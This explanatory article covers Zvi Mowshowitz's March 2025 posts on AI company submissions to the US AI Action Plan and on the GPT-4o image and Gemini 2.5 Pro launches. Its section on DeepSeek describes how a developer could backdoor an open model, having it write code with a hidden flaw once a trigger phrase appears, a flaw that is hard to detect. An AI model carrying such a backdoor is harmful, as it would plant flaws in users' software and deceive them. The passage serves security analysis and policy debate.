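# Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2025 posts on the US AI Action Plan, GPT-4o images and Gemini 2.5

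## The newsletter and the government's request for comments

In early 2025 the United States government asked the public for advice on its AI Action Plan, a policy document that President Donald Trump had ordered in January and that the White House published in July. More than ten thousand people, companies and organisations replied. In March, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who covers AI full time, reviewed several of the most prominent replies in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. At the end of the month he wrote about two new products, the image generator that OpenAI had built into its GPT-4o model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both sets of posts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them.

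### How the newsletter works

Mowshowitz describes *Don't Worry About the Vase* as primarily a blog about AI, and says he is now a journalist. He usually publishes five posts a week, one of which is a long numbered roundup that follows much the same order each time. It opens with what language models are and are not good for, under the heading "mundane utility" (ordinary practical value), then moves on to everyday harms, new products and deals. It also covers catastrophic and existential risk, the latter meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He does not expect everyone to read all of it, and bolds the parts he considers unusually important in the table of contents. According to an episode listing on fyyd for interviewer Rob Wiblin's podcast, Mowshowitz had spent as much time as anyone in the world tracking AI over the previous two years. This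 is a host's praise for a guest, but Mowshowitz's output makes it believable. The blog's front page shows AI #165 on 23 April 2026, exactly 58 weeks after AI #107, an average of one issue a week.

Mowshowitz gives larger subjects their own posts, where he usually sets out what someone else wrote and then judges it. *OpenAI #11* goes through OpenAI's advice to the White House request by request, quotes its most heated passage, on copyright, and answers it in the next line. His product reviews contain more quotation and less comment. *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* ("state of the art") reprints replies from more than two dozen people he had asked for their impressions, and adds only short remarks. He sorted the replies but says he barely selected among them, and one appears twice. They came from followers who felt they had something to report, so the thread is closer to word of mouth than to a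 survey.

When Mowshowitz quotes others, he corrects typos and capitals, moves paragraph breaks and shortens passages, mostly without marking the changes, and he tells readers to check the original where it matters. He also warns that he cannot fully fact-check at the speed he works, and that the web version of a post is more accurate than the email because he often makes corrections after sending it. The newsletter is free to read, and a paid subscription is in effect a donation. He says he avoids heavily political topics as much as he can because they bring "more heat than light", though the posts on the Action Plan probably stretch that rule a little. His posts, including *OpenAI #11* and the Gemini review, also appear on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the dangers of advanced AI are a common topic.

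Five posts from March 2025 carry the arguments that matter here:

- *AI #107*, 13 March. The weekly roundup, with a section on the advice that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had sent to the White House.
- *OpenAI #11: America Action Plan*, week of 17 March. OpenAI's advice, taken alone.
- *More on Various AI Action Plans*, week of 24 March. Google's advice and that of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, with a second look at OpenAI's and at the best defence of it that Mowshowitz had found.
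- *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, week of 24 March. The new image generator.
- *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, week of 24 March. Warm praise for Google's model, and a complaint that Google had released it without a system card. A system card, or model card, is a developer's document on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, published at or near release.

### What the White House asked

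The Action Plan began with Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. He had already rescinded President Joe Biden's order on AI, which, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, put some light guardrails on technology companies and told federal agencies to prepare for AI. The new order required agencies to review the policies they had adopted under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of the new policy. News accounts sometimes merge the two steps. GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump’s AI policy*, for example, credits the order that mandated the plan with scrapping Biden's rules.

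The order replaced the old rules with an aim, to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and gave the president's advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write a plan for achieving it. The plan would be the first good evidence of what the administration wanted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* observed that the administration had not yet stated many positions on AI development or safety, and cited Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, who thought the order mainly gave the new team more time.

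The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was responsible for gathering outside advice. On 6 February it opened a request for information, a US agency's formal invitation to the public to comment. According to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and hosts the replies, OSTP asked which priority actions would sustain and enhance America's AI dominance, and how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Anyone could answer, including academics, companies, industry groups, and state, local and tribal governments.

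A respondent who believed that AI companies needed more rules had to dispute the question's premise or present the rules as a means to dominance. Vice President J.D. Vance was more direct while the comment period was open. He told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", Platformer reported.

The comment period closed on Saturday 15 March. OpenAI's submission is dated 13 March and carries the name of Christopher Lehane, the executive in charge of it. OpenAI (2025) begins with a notice allowing the government to reuse the contents without attribution, followed by the executive order's policy statement. A company's influence on the plan would be hard to trace, because the White House did not have to say where an idea came from, and a resemblance between a submission and the plan could also mean that several respondents had asked for the same thing.

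By the Monday, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) had already compared the submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Meta had not made its proposals public, although Platformer obtained a copy from the company. The first estimates of the total were above 8,000 comments. NITRD eventually published 10,068, after staff removed duplicates, off-topic messages and sensitive personal information.

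### Who answered

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper from June, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 submissions: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a language model to sort the full set of comments by type of sender and give each comment a primary and a secondary label from a list of six worldviews: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In their scheme, a "safety advocate" puts long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI first.

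Before the full run they compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on the worldview about 85 percent of the time. They chose Gemini because it cost much less, refined their instructions to it, and corrected a few errors by hand. The model also excluded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, such as a plea to bring data centers to Utah. Of the 9,583 that remained, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from a category labeled "civil society."

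"Civil society" in this count includes every private individual who wrote, along with universities, governments, trade associations and big companies outside technology, such as Boeing and JPMorgan. The last number therefore means that about 97 percent of the usable comments came from outside the technology industry, but it is little guide to what those respondents had in common.

The worldview labels also deserve caution. The 85 percent agreement between two models measures consistency, but both can make the same mistake, and the paper reports no comparable figure for agreement with human readers. The model was also instructed to label any comment that stressed American AI leadership in international competition a national security hawk, and to keep it out of the responsible-AI group even if it mentioned risk governance, unless its focus was clearly on fairness or ethics. Because the consultation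 asked how to keep America dominant, this rule will label as hawks many people who were only answering in the terms of the question.

A smaller doubt concerns the filter, which removed a comment saying that AI "has no place in the future of America", even though that is a policy view, however blunt. Similar views did get through. The paper describes 463 civil society comments for which the model found no valid second label, and most of them flatly opposed AI. Commenters objected that AI companies had stolen creative work, that the technology was overhyped, and that it would eliminate jobs and damage the environment. Some wanted development to stop altogether.

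The close reading of the 45 is the more reliable half of the study. Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies agreed on American leadership and light regulation but on little else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon pressed for speed, while Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust and documentation. Venture capital investors were the most hostile to rules of any kind. Industry and civil society differed most sharply over preemption, which is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Many companies wanted it, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, whereas civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. Companies also disagreed over export controls, the US rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. They differed over the controls on advanced AI chips and over whether controls should also cover AI models.

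The paper found that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic the notable exception. It later groups Intel with Anthropic, but because of proposals such as sealed-off areas of a chip that protect data while a program runs. Such protections prevent tampering but don't show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so Intel's inclusion does little to change the finding. Anthropic is also a less clear-cut example, because it argued for testing on national security grounds and the paper counts it among the security hawks as well. Mowshowitz, who judges such documents by whether they address the risk of human extinction, thought even Anthropic had pushed existential risk aside.

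Civil society groups did talk about safety, but they meant harm already happening to particular people. In the submissions that Carvão and colleagues read, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public notice and comment before agencies buy AI tools. Mowshowitz wrote little about these concerns. He reviewed four submissions at length, three from AI companies and one from a think tank. Of the rest, he gave the most space to a protest by Hollywood performers and directors over copyright. His reviews cover the best-connected respondents and don't represent the response as a whole.

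Platformer searched four large companies' submissions for the word "safety", a cruder measure than the Harvard study's, and got a similar result. The word appears once in OpenAI's submission and once in Google's, each more than a dozen pages long, and not at all in Meta's. Anthropic's uses it only in the name of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tested frontier models at the time. Platformer's columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but anyone with the documents can repeat the count.

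The count measures vocabulary, and in March 2025 respondents had good reason to choose their words carefully. According to *More on Various AI Action Plans*, Google treated chemical and biological weapons risks as real in its submission. Anthropic asked the government to build up its capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with AI risk as the pill and national security as the peanut butter. Mowshowitz thought everyone who wrote in had to choose between saying what needed saying and saying it in a way the administration would listen to, and that the choice revealed a good deal about who they were.

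## Mid-March 2025: what AI companies asked for and how Mowshowitz judged it

Anthropic sent its advice to the White House on 6 March, a week before OpenAI and Google sent theirs, and Mowshowitz reviewed it first.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. It first asked the government to learn how to test such systems for national security dangers. It wanted the administration to keep AISI, have the federal standards agency NIST develop tests with the companies, and give the testers classified computing facilities. To support this request, Anthropic cited its own findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,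 answered most questions about such weapons even when the asker clearly meant harm.

Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls. It asked for restrictions on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that the existing controls did not cover. The H20 is worse than the more powerful H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts. Anthropic also wanted to lower a threshold in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers and let buyers in the middle tier order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a review. It did not propose a specific figure. The Institute for Progress (2025) warned in its own submission that a smuggler with 60 shell companies, each ordering up to the limit, could collect 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centers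 then under construction would hold.

The remaining requests were for closer contact between AI companies and intelligence agencies to prevent model theft; 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027; AI tools for federal employees wherever they handle text, images, audio or video; and new survey questions to track AI's economic effects.

Mowshowitz supported nearly all of these proposals but was still dismayed. He took no position on the H20 or the 1,700-chip threshold. He called the proposals a "least you can do" agenda because, apart from the export controls, almost every item was something the government would do itself, without burdening industry. He thought a company that expected the world to be transformed and endangered within a few years should have been willing to ask for something that hurt. He also doubted that Anthropic had made the best of its narrow brief. Even an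 administration that cared only about America winning would benefit from better security and more openness at the companies, so Anthropic could have asked for more of both.

The submission largely supports Mowshowitz's view. Its most expensive requests would fall on chip sellers, while Anthropic stood to gain from cheaper power and government contracts. But Mowshowitz slightly overstated the point when he wrote that the testing proposals involved no requirements on any private entity. Anthropic said that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to judge the evidence. The submission came closest to the risk that concerns Mowshowitz most when it proposed a study of the security requirements that might become necessary to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, meaning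 those that act with little supervision.

A week later, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's advice "relatively strong" compared with OpenAI's. The modesty of Anthropic's requests may also have helped get them adopted. After the plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission.

### OpenAI and the states

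OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, a common front against Chinese AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and proposed a voluntary partnership run by the Department of Commerce. Companies that joined would help the government keep up with AI's risks and abilities. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024.

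Mowshowitz read this as a demand that nobody regulate AI at any level, "including exemption from all liability", which presents the worst case of a vague sentence as the actual request. The wording is narrower, since the protections would go only to participating companies, and the only one Lehane specified was from state rules on frontier model security. Elsewhere he endorsed holding developers accountable when they break "clear, common-sense technical standards". But the word "including" leaves room for other protections, and Lehane complained about "some state-based liability regimes" without saying which. Most American injury law is state law, so a generous Congress could interpret that phrase very broadly.

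Mowshowitz had a stronger case when he called the proposal legally incoherent. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, which the White House could support but not pass. Lehane also did not explain how joining a voluntary program would exempt one company from a state law that still bound its competitor.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thought this was the companies' most important tactic. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, he said that when companies complain about "fragmented" regulation, they mean they want to stop state laws like SB 1047. Both submissions were fairly open about this. OpenAI named the bill, and Google called for preemption in the same sentence in which it warned of fragmentation.

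### DeepSeek and hidden backdoors

Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and compared it with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. He warned against building critical infrastructure on its models, saying the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to "manipulate its models to cause harm". He wanted Washington to coordinate global bans on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips. He also listed a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks as one possible security condition for data centers in friendly countries. Mowshowitz headed his discussion "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek". The heading is fair about the target, since Lehane had accused DeepSeek of compromising users' privacy and security, but the proposal would not have stopped an American from downloading DeepSeek's R1 model.

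Mowshowitz thought the warning rested on a misunderstanding. DeepSeek releases open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download and run. When a hospital or power company runs its own copy, DeepSeek has no connection to the machine, so it cannot change the model or collect data. This makes the model a poor comparison to telecommunications equipment that depends on its maker for updates.

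This rules out tampering after release, but a developer could still tamper with a model before releasing it. The developer could train the model to write sound computer code until it meets a certain phrase, and then to write code with a hidden flaw. Every downloaded copy would have this defect, even if nobody could alter the copies remotely. The Institute for Progress raised this worry, writing that open models can contain backdoors "which we have no reliable way of detecting". It proposed prizes for models that come with positive proof of having none.

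Lehane evidently had something similar in mind, because he also asked the government to evaluate foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". His sentence about compulsion can cover an order given before or after a model's release. So Mowshowitz corrected a confusion about data, which is at risk when people use DeepSeek's own service but not when they run their own copy, but he did not refute the security argument. A week later he summarized the Institute for Progress's point about backdoors and did not revisit what he had written about OpenAI.

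His second objection was that banning a competitor tends to ruin the industry the ban is supposed to protect. He cited the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. The head of the oil company Saudi Aramco had just said that DeepSeek's AI was making a big difference to its operations, and Mowshowitz thought American companies should respond by offering Aramco something better. Platformer was also suspicious of the sudden alarm over DeepSeek, noting that OpenAI and Meta were using it to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known.

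### Copyright, and the proposals he liked

On copyright, Mowshowitz objected less to OpenAI's position than to its argument. Lehane held that training on copyrighted work falls under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without permission. Mowshowitz called that defensible, though he would prefer mandatory licensing that pays creators, as with music on the radio. He was astonished by Lehane's claim that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He replied that returns to data diminish steeply, so losing some percentage of it could not decide the race.

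Lehane's own submission offers some support for this reply. Earlier in it, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, losing a tenth of the resources would reduce intelligence by about 15 percent of what doubling them would add. But the rule is rough, and computing power can't always replace data. Mowshowitz was also assuming a small loss. Nearly everything published in recent decades is under copyright, so a company with neither fair use nor licenses would lose most modern writing. Much therefore depends on whether AI companies could license this material, which Lehane did not discuss. His requests were mild compared with his warning. He asked the government to resist foreign copyright rules, keep track of how much data American companies can get, open up its own data, and weigh in on lawsuits where it saw fit.

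Mowshowitz quoted a legal objection from Alexander Doria, who works on models trained only on open data. Doria argued that fair use is easier to defend when the new product does not compete with the original, and that OpenAI was now selling tools that do the work of writers, journalists and encyclopedia editors. Lehane answered that training does not erode the commercial value of existing works, which is the point the two sides dispute. Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett, Ron Howard and many other artists signed a letter accusing Google and OpenAI of seeking "a special government exemption" despite having ample money to pay. Mowshowitz found the letter "unexpectedly polite".

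Mowshowitz liked much of OpenAI's section on infrastructure. Lehane wrote that a power transmission line can take ten years or more to complete, and proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up approvals and special economic zones with faster permits. Mowshowitz favored both as long as they removed obstacles and did not hand out money, which he thought private investors needed only in chip manufacturing. He also called digitizing the government's paper records a great idea, but pointed out that China could read them too if everyone could. He dismissed the job-training strategy because he thinks such programs rarely work.

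### Google and the Institute for Progress

Google asked for many of the same things in a calmer tone. Google's submission (2025) called for new power lines and faster permits, lighter export rules for cloud companies, preemption of state laws on frontier models, and freedom to train on publicly available material. Mowshowitz described it as mostly "Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying". He approved of the energy proposals and of a plan to make it easier to challenge patents granted in error, but he had three main objections.

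He objected first to preemption, which he again called a request for "a total free pass". Google did want a national framework focused on security in place of state law. It asked the government to maintain its own ability to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and to work with industry on standards and safeguards. But the evaluations it described for the Commerce Department were voluntary, so a company could decline one without penalty under Google's proposals.

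He also objected to Google's proposal to regulate AI by use, with rules for specific applications built on each sector's existing rules. Google argued that autocorrect and an emergency-room system carry different risks. Mowshowitz thought this approach would burden every ordinary business that uses AI and still miss the real dangers. His reasoning is easy to follow if one fears what a very capable model could do in anyone's hands, or on its own, because examining hospitals and banks separately would not reveal that danger.

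His third objection was to Google's statement that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". He was content to let users harm themselves but thought an absolute rule went well beyond that. Google's own argument supports his objection. Google said that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and developers control a model's testing and built-in safeguards before release. If they do that work carelessly, misuse by others is partly their fault, but Google made no exception for that case.

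Mowshowitz read Google's submission too generously on copyright. He thought its wording left room for compensating the owners, and quoted it as saying that training could proceed "without impacting rights holders". Google had written "without significantly impacting rightsholders", and it praised copyright exceptions for sparing developers lengthy negotiations with data holders, which leaves little room for payment. Google also opposed broad disclosure rules, citing model cards as "already an industry norm", but it weakened that argument later that month by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

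Mowshowitz liked the Institute for Progress's proposals best. It wanted the government to help build data centers of at least five gigawatts in special zones, and to require strong security from the companies in return. It proposed large research programs on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), tamper-resistant chips, and software mathematically proven to be free of bugs. It also asked for controls on the H20 and easier visas for AI researchers. Mowshowitz called the proposals "a pretty good list", with some tactical mistakes. He thought one mistake was the institute's warning that AISI might drift into writing general guidelines unless the White House gave it a national security mission. He feared this would help the people who wanted to abolish AISI because they wrongly believed it already worked on such guidelines.

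Mowshowitz was "deeply disappointed" by what he called the Institute for Progress's complete failure to consider existential or catastrophic risks other than authoritarianism. He was right that its submission did not consider existential risk, but it did consider other catastrophic risks. He quoted the institute as saying that some models "will need to be kept secure from adversaries", but his ellipsis left out a reference to models with dangerous abilities "in areas like cybersecurity and biotechnology". A later section of the submission also names biological and chemical weapons. He suspected, probably correctly, that the institute was promoting measures useful against existential risk by citing their other benefits. He said he had done some of this in his own proposals but thought the institute took it too far.

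### The argument over vice signaling

Mowshowitz's harshest criticism was of OpenAI's tone. He thought Lehane's talk of prevailing over Communist China was a clear case of "vice signaling", by which he means deliberately presenting oneself as unscrupulous to win over an audience that rewards it. He had complained before in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, a post on the policy paper from which Lehane drew most of the March proposals. There he asked the company to lobby "with at least some style and grace". He did not accuse everyone at OpenAI of vice signaling, and he praised the company's published rules for how its models should behave and its writing on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

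John Pressman, a writer on AI, offered what Mowshowitz considered the best defense of OpenAI's submission. Pressman argued that the administration had asked how America could get ahead and stay ahead, and that it rewarded swagger, so OpenAI wrote with swagger. He still saw sensible advice to tighten export controls on China, treat allies better and build more data centers. He had expected to rate the submission zero or one out of five, but gave it a three. The text supports him on those points. In it, Lehane suggested moving more friendly countries into the top tier for chip exports and extending the controls on China to more kinds of chips. But Pressman's list leaves out preemption and copyright, where Mowshowitz saw the worst self-interest. Both men regretted that OpenAI did not discuss a superintelligent system out of human control.

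An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon made a related argument in reply to the journalist Shakeel Hashim. Hashim had asked how OpenAI could send such a document after saying its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Roon replied that the document did mention those threats, which it does with an abbreviation in parentheses, and that OpenAI had to work out what the White House would be receptive to. Google and Anthropic were writing to the same White House, and Hashim was right to answer that they had made much more significant suggestions.

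This comparison also matters for Mowshowitz's reply to Pressman. He argued that even if the assignment called for vice signaling, OpenAI had sent a "strong, costly and credible" signal, which was evidence about the company, and that sending it would change the company too. Because the submissions to the administration differed in tone, the tone of each is evidence about its sender as well as the administration. Anthropic wrote of keeping America dominant over China, and the Institute for Progress warned about authoritarianism, but neither said that America would lose the race unless the organization's own legal position prevailed. The submission furthest from OpenAI's in tone came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long focused on the dangers of advanced AI. In the summary of its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence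 (AI) Action Plan*, MIRI stated openly that AI poses existential risks to humanity and argued that its recommendations made sense whatever one thought of the odds.

So the tone was partly a choice, though it is harder to say whose. Pressman doubted that Lehane spoke for the staff, and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought people drawn to public relations tend to seek influence without holding consistent beliefs about the subject. If they are right, the signal is better evidence about OpenAI's lobbyists than about the people who decide which models to release, whose record Mowshowitz considered mostly fine. The signal may also not have been very "costly", since Mowshowitz acknowledged the common view that too few people would penalize OpenAI for writing this way.

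Pressman then used the argument against Mowshowitz. He said that someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone has no reason to be honest about it, since telling the truth would be like telling an axe murderer where his victim is. The example comes from Kant, who notoriously held that lying is wrong even then. Mowshowitz found the accusation maddening because no amount of honesty seemed to count against it. He gave two reasons why people with his fears should not deceive others.

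One argument is that the problem is so complicated that only someone with very high standards of evidence could see the danger coming or work out what to do about it, and a person willing to lie for the cause would not have kept those standards. The other is that people worried about AI have to persuade officials to accept extraordinary claims and act on a chain of reasoning before any disaster has occurred. They will have to do this repeatedly, with people who remember, so even a little deception would destroy the trust they need. He said that in the few cases where someone had broken the rule, it had backfired massively, but he did not identify those cases.

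The second reason is stronger. Wartime intelligence services deceive their enemies and still reason well, so people can evidently lie and think clearly, at least for a while. A reputation for honesty is harder to rebuild, and a movement that asks people to believe it in advance has little else to offer. Mowshowitz allowed that a real axe-murderer case might arise, with a single decisive moment and a lie that would certainly work, but hoped he would still try very hard not to tell it. He did not extend this rule to silence, and he ranked Anthropic's submission well above OpenAI's even though he described Anthropic as "strategically biting their tongue".

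## Late March 2025: GPT-4o image generation and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI and Google both released products on 25 March, less than two weeks after writing to the White House. OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users. The images drew most of the attention, and Mowshowitz wrote a separate post about them on 26 March. But when he asked his followers about Gemini, he got the most positive responses he had yet seen in such a thread.

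### How the new image generator worked

Previously, ChatGPT's language model made pictures by writing a text prompt and sending it to DALL·E 3, a separate image model, so anything the prompt left out was lost. With "native" generation, the language model makes the image itself. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI contrasted DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the new generator, which is autoregressive. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines the whole picture over many steps. An autoregressive model produces one piece after another, each depending on the pieces before it, which is also how language models write text. The title of *No elephants*, a post about the change in the newsletter One Useful Thing, refers to an old failure in which asking for a room without elephants often produced a room with one, because the word "elephant" was in the prompt.

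The same model handles the conversation and the picture, so a user can ask for one change at a time and keep the rest. OpenAI's example in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) was a video game character who looks the same through many revisions. OpenAI also claimed that the model could put legible text in a picture and handle 10 to 20 different objects in a scene, where other systems struggled with five to eight. But generation was slow, and an image could take up to a minute.

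Independent testers mostly agreed. On release day, the programmer Simon Willison uploaded a selfie and asked for a bear in it. He liked the result, although the model had mangled the lettering on his T-shirt, and noted that Google's Gemini had offered native images first. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), posted at New York University, describes a more demanding test. ChatGPT got three attempts at each of a set of odd requests, with an explanation of the mistake after each failure. It failed 11 of them in November 2024. By July 2025 it was "very substantially improved", though still imperfect.

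### The case for fewer refusals

OpenAI also loosened its rules on public figures. It had tried to keep them out of DALL·E's pictures, but the new generator would depict any adult public figure who had not opted out. ChatGPT would still refuse to imitate a living artist by name, which OpenAI called a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the tool, and it would not edit photorealistic pictures of children. Every image carried C2PA metadata, an industry-standard label recording where a file came from. A screenshot removes this label, so OpenAI also built an internal tool to recognize its own images.

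Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that small everyday pleasures, such as a better meme, should not have to outweigh a hypothetical worst case. She added that nobody counts the good uses that a ban prevents. Her best example was that the model used to refuse requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or give them more Asian-looking eyes, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian.

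Jang's argument is persuasive about requests like these, where the refusal protected nobody, but weaker on public figures. She preferred an opt-out list because OpenAI would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. But the list leaves it to the people depicted to opt out, so it doesn't help anyone who has never heard of it. She also considered users and the people depicted, but not the artists whose work was used to train the model.

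OpenAI measured how often its safeguards let through forbidden images and how often they wrongly refused acceptable requests. It ran thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden images. With only the automatic filters on prompts and finished pictures, 4.5 percent of the results broke the rules, and the system wrongly refused 5.9 percent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, violations fell to 2.9 percent but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. On prompts meant to resemble real use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1 percent with or without the chat model's refusals. Violations there were about 7 percent, higher than in the adversarial test, and OpenAI did not explain why. Those prompts came from sensitive categories, so the figure doesn't mean that 7 percent of all ChatGPT pictures broke the rules.

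Mowshowitz sympathized with Jang's side. In his 13 March roundup, he had praised the image editing in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but complained that Google was "the Fun Police" for refusing edits that would have done little harm. He made the same complaint about Gemini 2.5's text. When a user got around that model's safeguards on release day, Mowshowitz wrote that Google should either build a robust system or let everyone have their fun.

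OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a successor released in April 2026, warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, and OpenAI added an invisible watermark to the metadata. OpenAI had run no new tests for catastrophic risks before the 2025 launch, but this time it asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures such as infographics. In a few cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances, and OpenAI added a filter for such images. Jang had said that OpenAI would change its rules as it learned, and in this case it made them stricter.

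### The Ghibli pictures

Users' favorite request was to redraw a photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. In *For a Brief Moment, Everything Was Ghibli*, Reidy (2025) traced the craze to a harmless post about earning goodwill at home by converting family photos, and found it a relief from the usual anger on social media. The less gentle images included a widely shared one of John F. Kennedy's assassination, according to Landymore in *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Studio Ghibli-Style Images After Trend Goes Viral*. The White House published another, of a crying woman under arrest whom it presented as an illegal immigrant.

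That last example comes from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), which also reported that a 2016 clip of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, was circulating again. In the clip, he calls an AI technology "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to one demonstration, years before this generator existed, so the clip is poor evidence of what he thought of these pictures. The studio had made no statement by 10 April.

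According to AINews, OpenAI's policy allowed users to copy the style of a studio such as Pixar or Ghibli but not that of an individual living artist. This distinction meant little for Ghibli, because Miyazaki was alive and had directed many of the films that people were imitating. ChatGPT did begin to block some Ghibli requests during the trend.

The copyright objection combines two complaints. The first is about the pictures, where the law mostly favors OpenAI because copyright protects particular works and not a general style. University of Sydney (2025) explained that a monopoly on a style would stifle everyone else's work, but said a very distinctive style might deserve more protection. Its example was the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name had reportedly appeared in more than 93,000 prompts to another image generator. The second complaint is about copying during training. Three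 artists had already sued several AI companies over that in late 2022, and OpenAI had just asked the White House to defend such training as fair use.

OpenAI said only that it had trained on a "vast variety of image styles", so outsiders could not tell whether the training data included frames from Ghibli's films. The Ghibli craze is also an awkward test of whether AI output competes with the original. AI-generated cartoons are unlikely to keep people from seeing a Miyazaki film, but they may well take customers from an illustrator who sells portraits on commission.

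### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) presented Google's release as a "thinking model", which works through a problem before it answers. It could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for several long books. Mowshowitz called it "America's next top large language model" and recommended it to anyone who mainly wanted reasoning or raw intelligence. He still preferred Claude for conversation and for coding that wasn't especially tricky, and GPT-4o for images.

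Google's own figures support those exceptions. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published in April, shows Gemini leading on difficult science questions but trailing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.8 percent to 70.3, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat Gemini on short factual questions, 62.5 percent to 52.9.

Mowshowitz relied more on other people's tests. On Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Gemini led the main ranking by 40 points, which under the Elo formula used for chess ratings means winning about 56 percent of the votes against the runner-up. On WebDev Arena, which ranks models by the web pages they build, Gemini came a distant second to Claude 3.7. Gemini scored 54.1 on an extended version of Connections, the *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort words into groups. OpenAI's o1-pro scored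 82.3, but it cost $200 a month and was much slower, and Mowshowitz thought Gemini's result was excellent for its speed and price. On WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, Gemini's failure rate was 9 percent, compared with 34 percent for Claude.

Several readers said Gemini was the first model to complete a task they had been trying on every new release. Mowshowitz called this "huge". One reader had it turn 50 pages of rough notes into a strategy. Another gave it failing code that had stumped OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and Gemini worked out that the code's tests were wrong. Readers also reported errors. In an algebra proof, Gemini got the first eight steps right, then invented a proof of a ninth step that was false. It also insisted that a watchmaker would employ astrophysicists.

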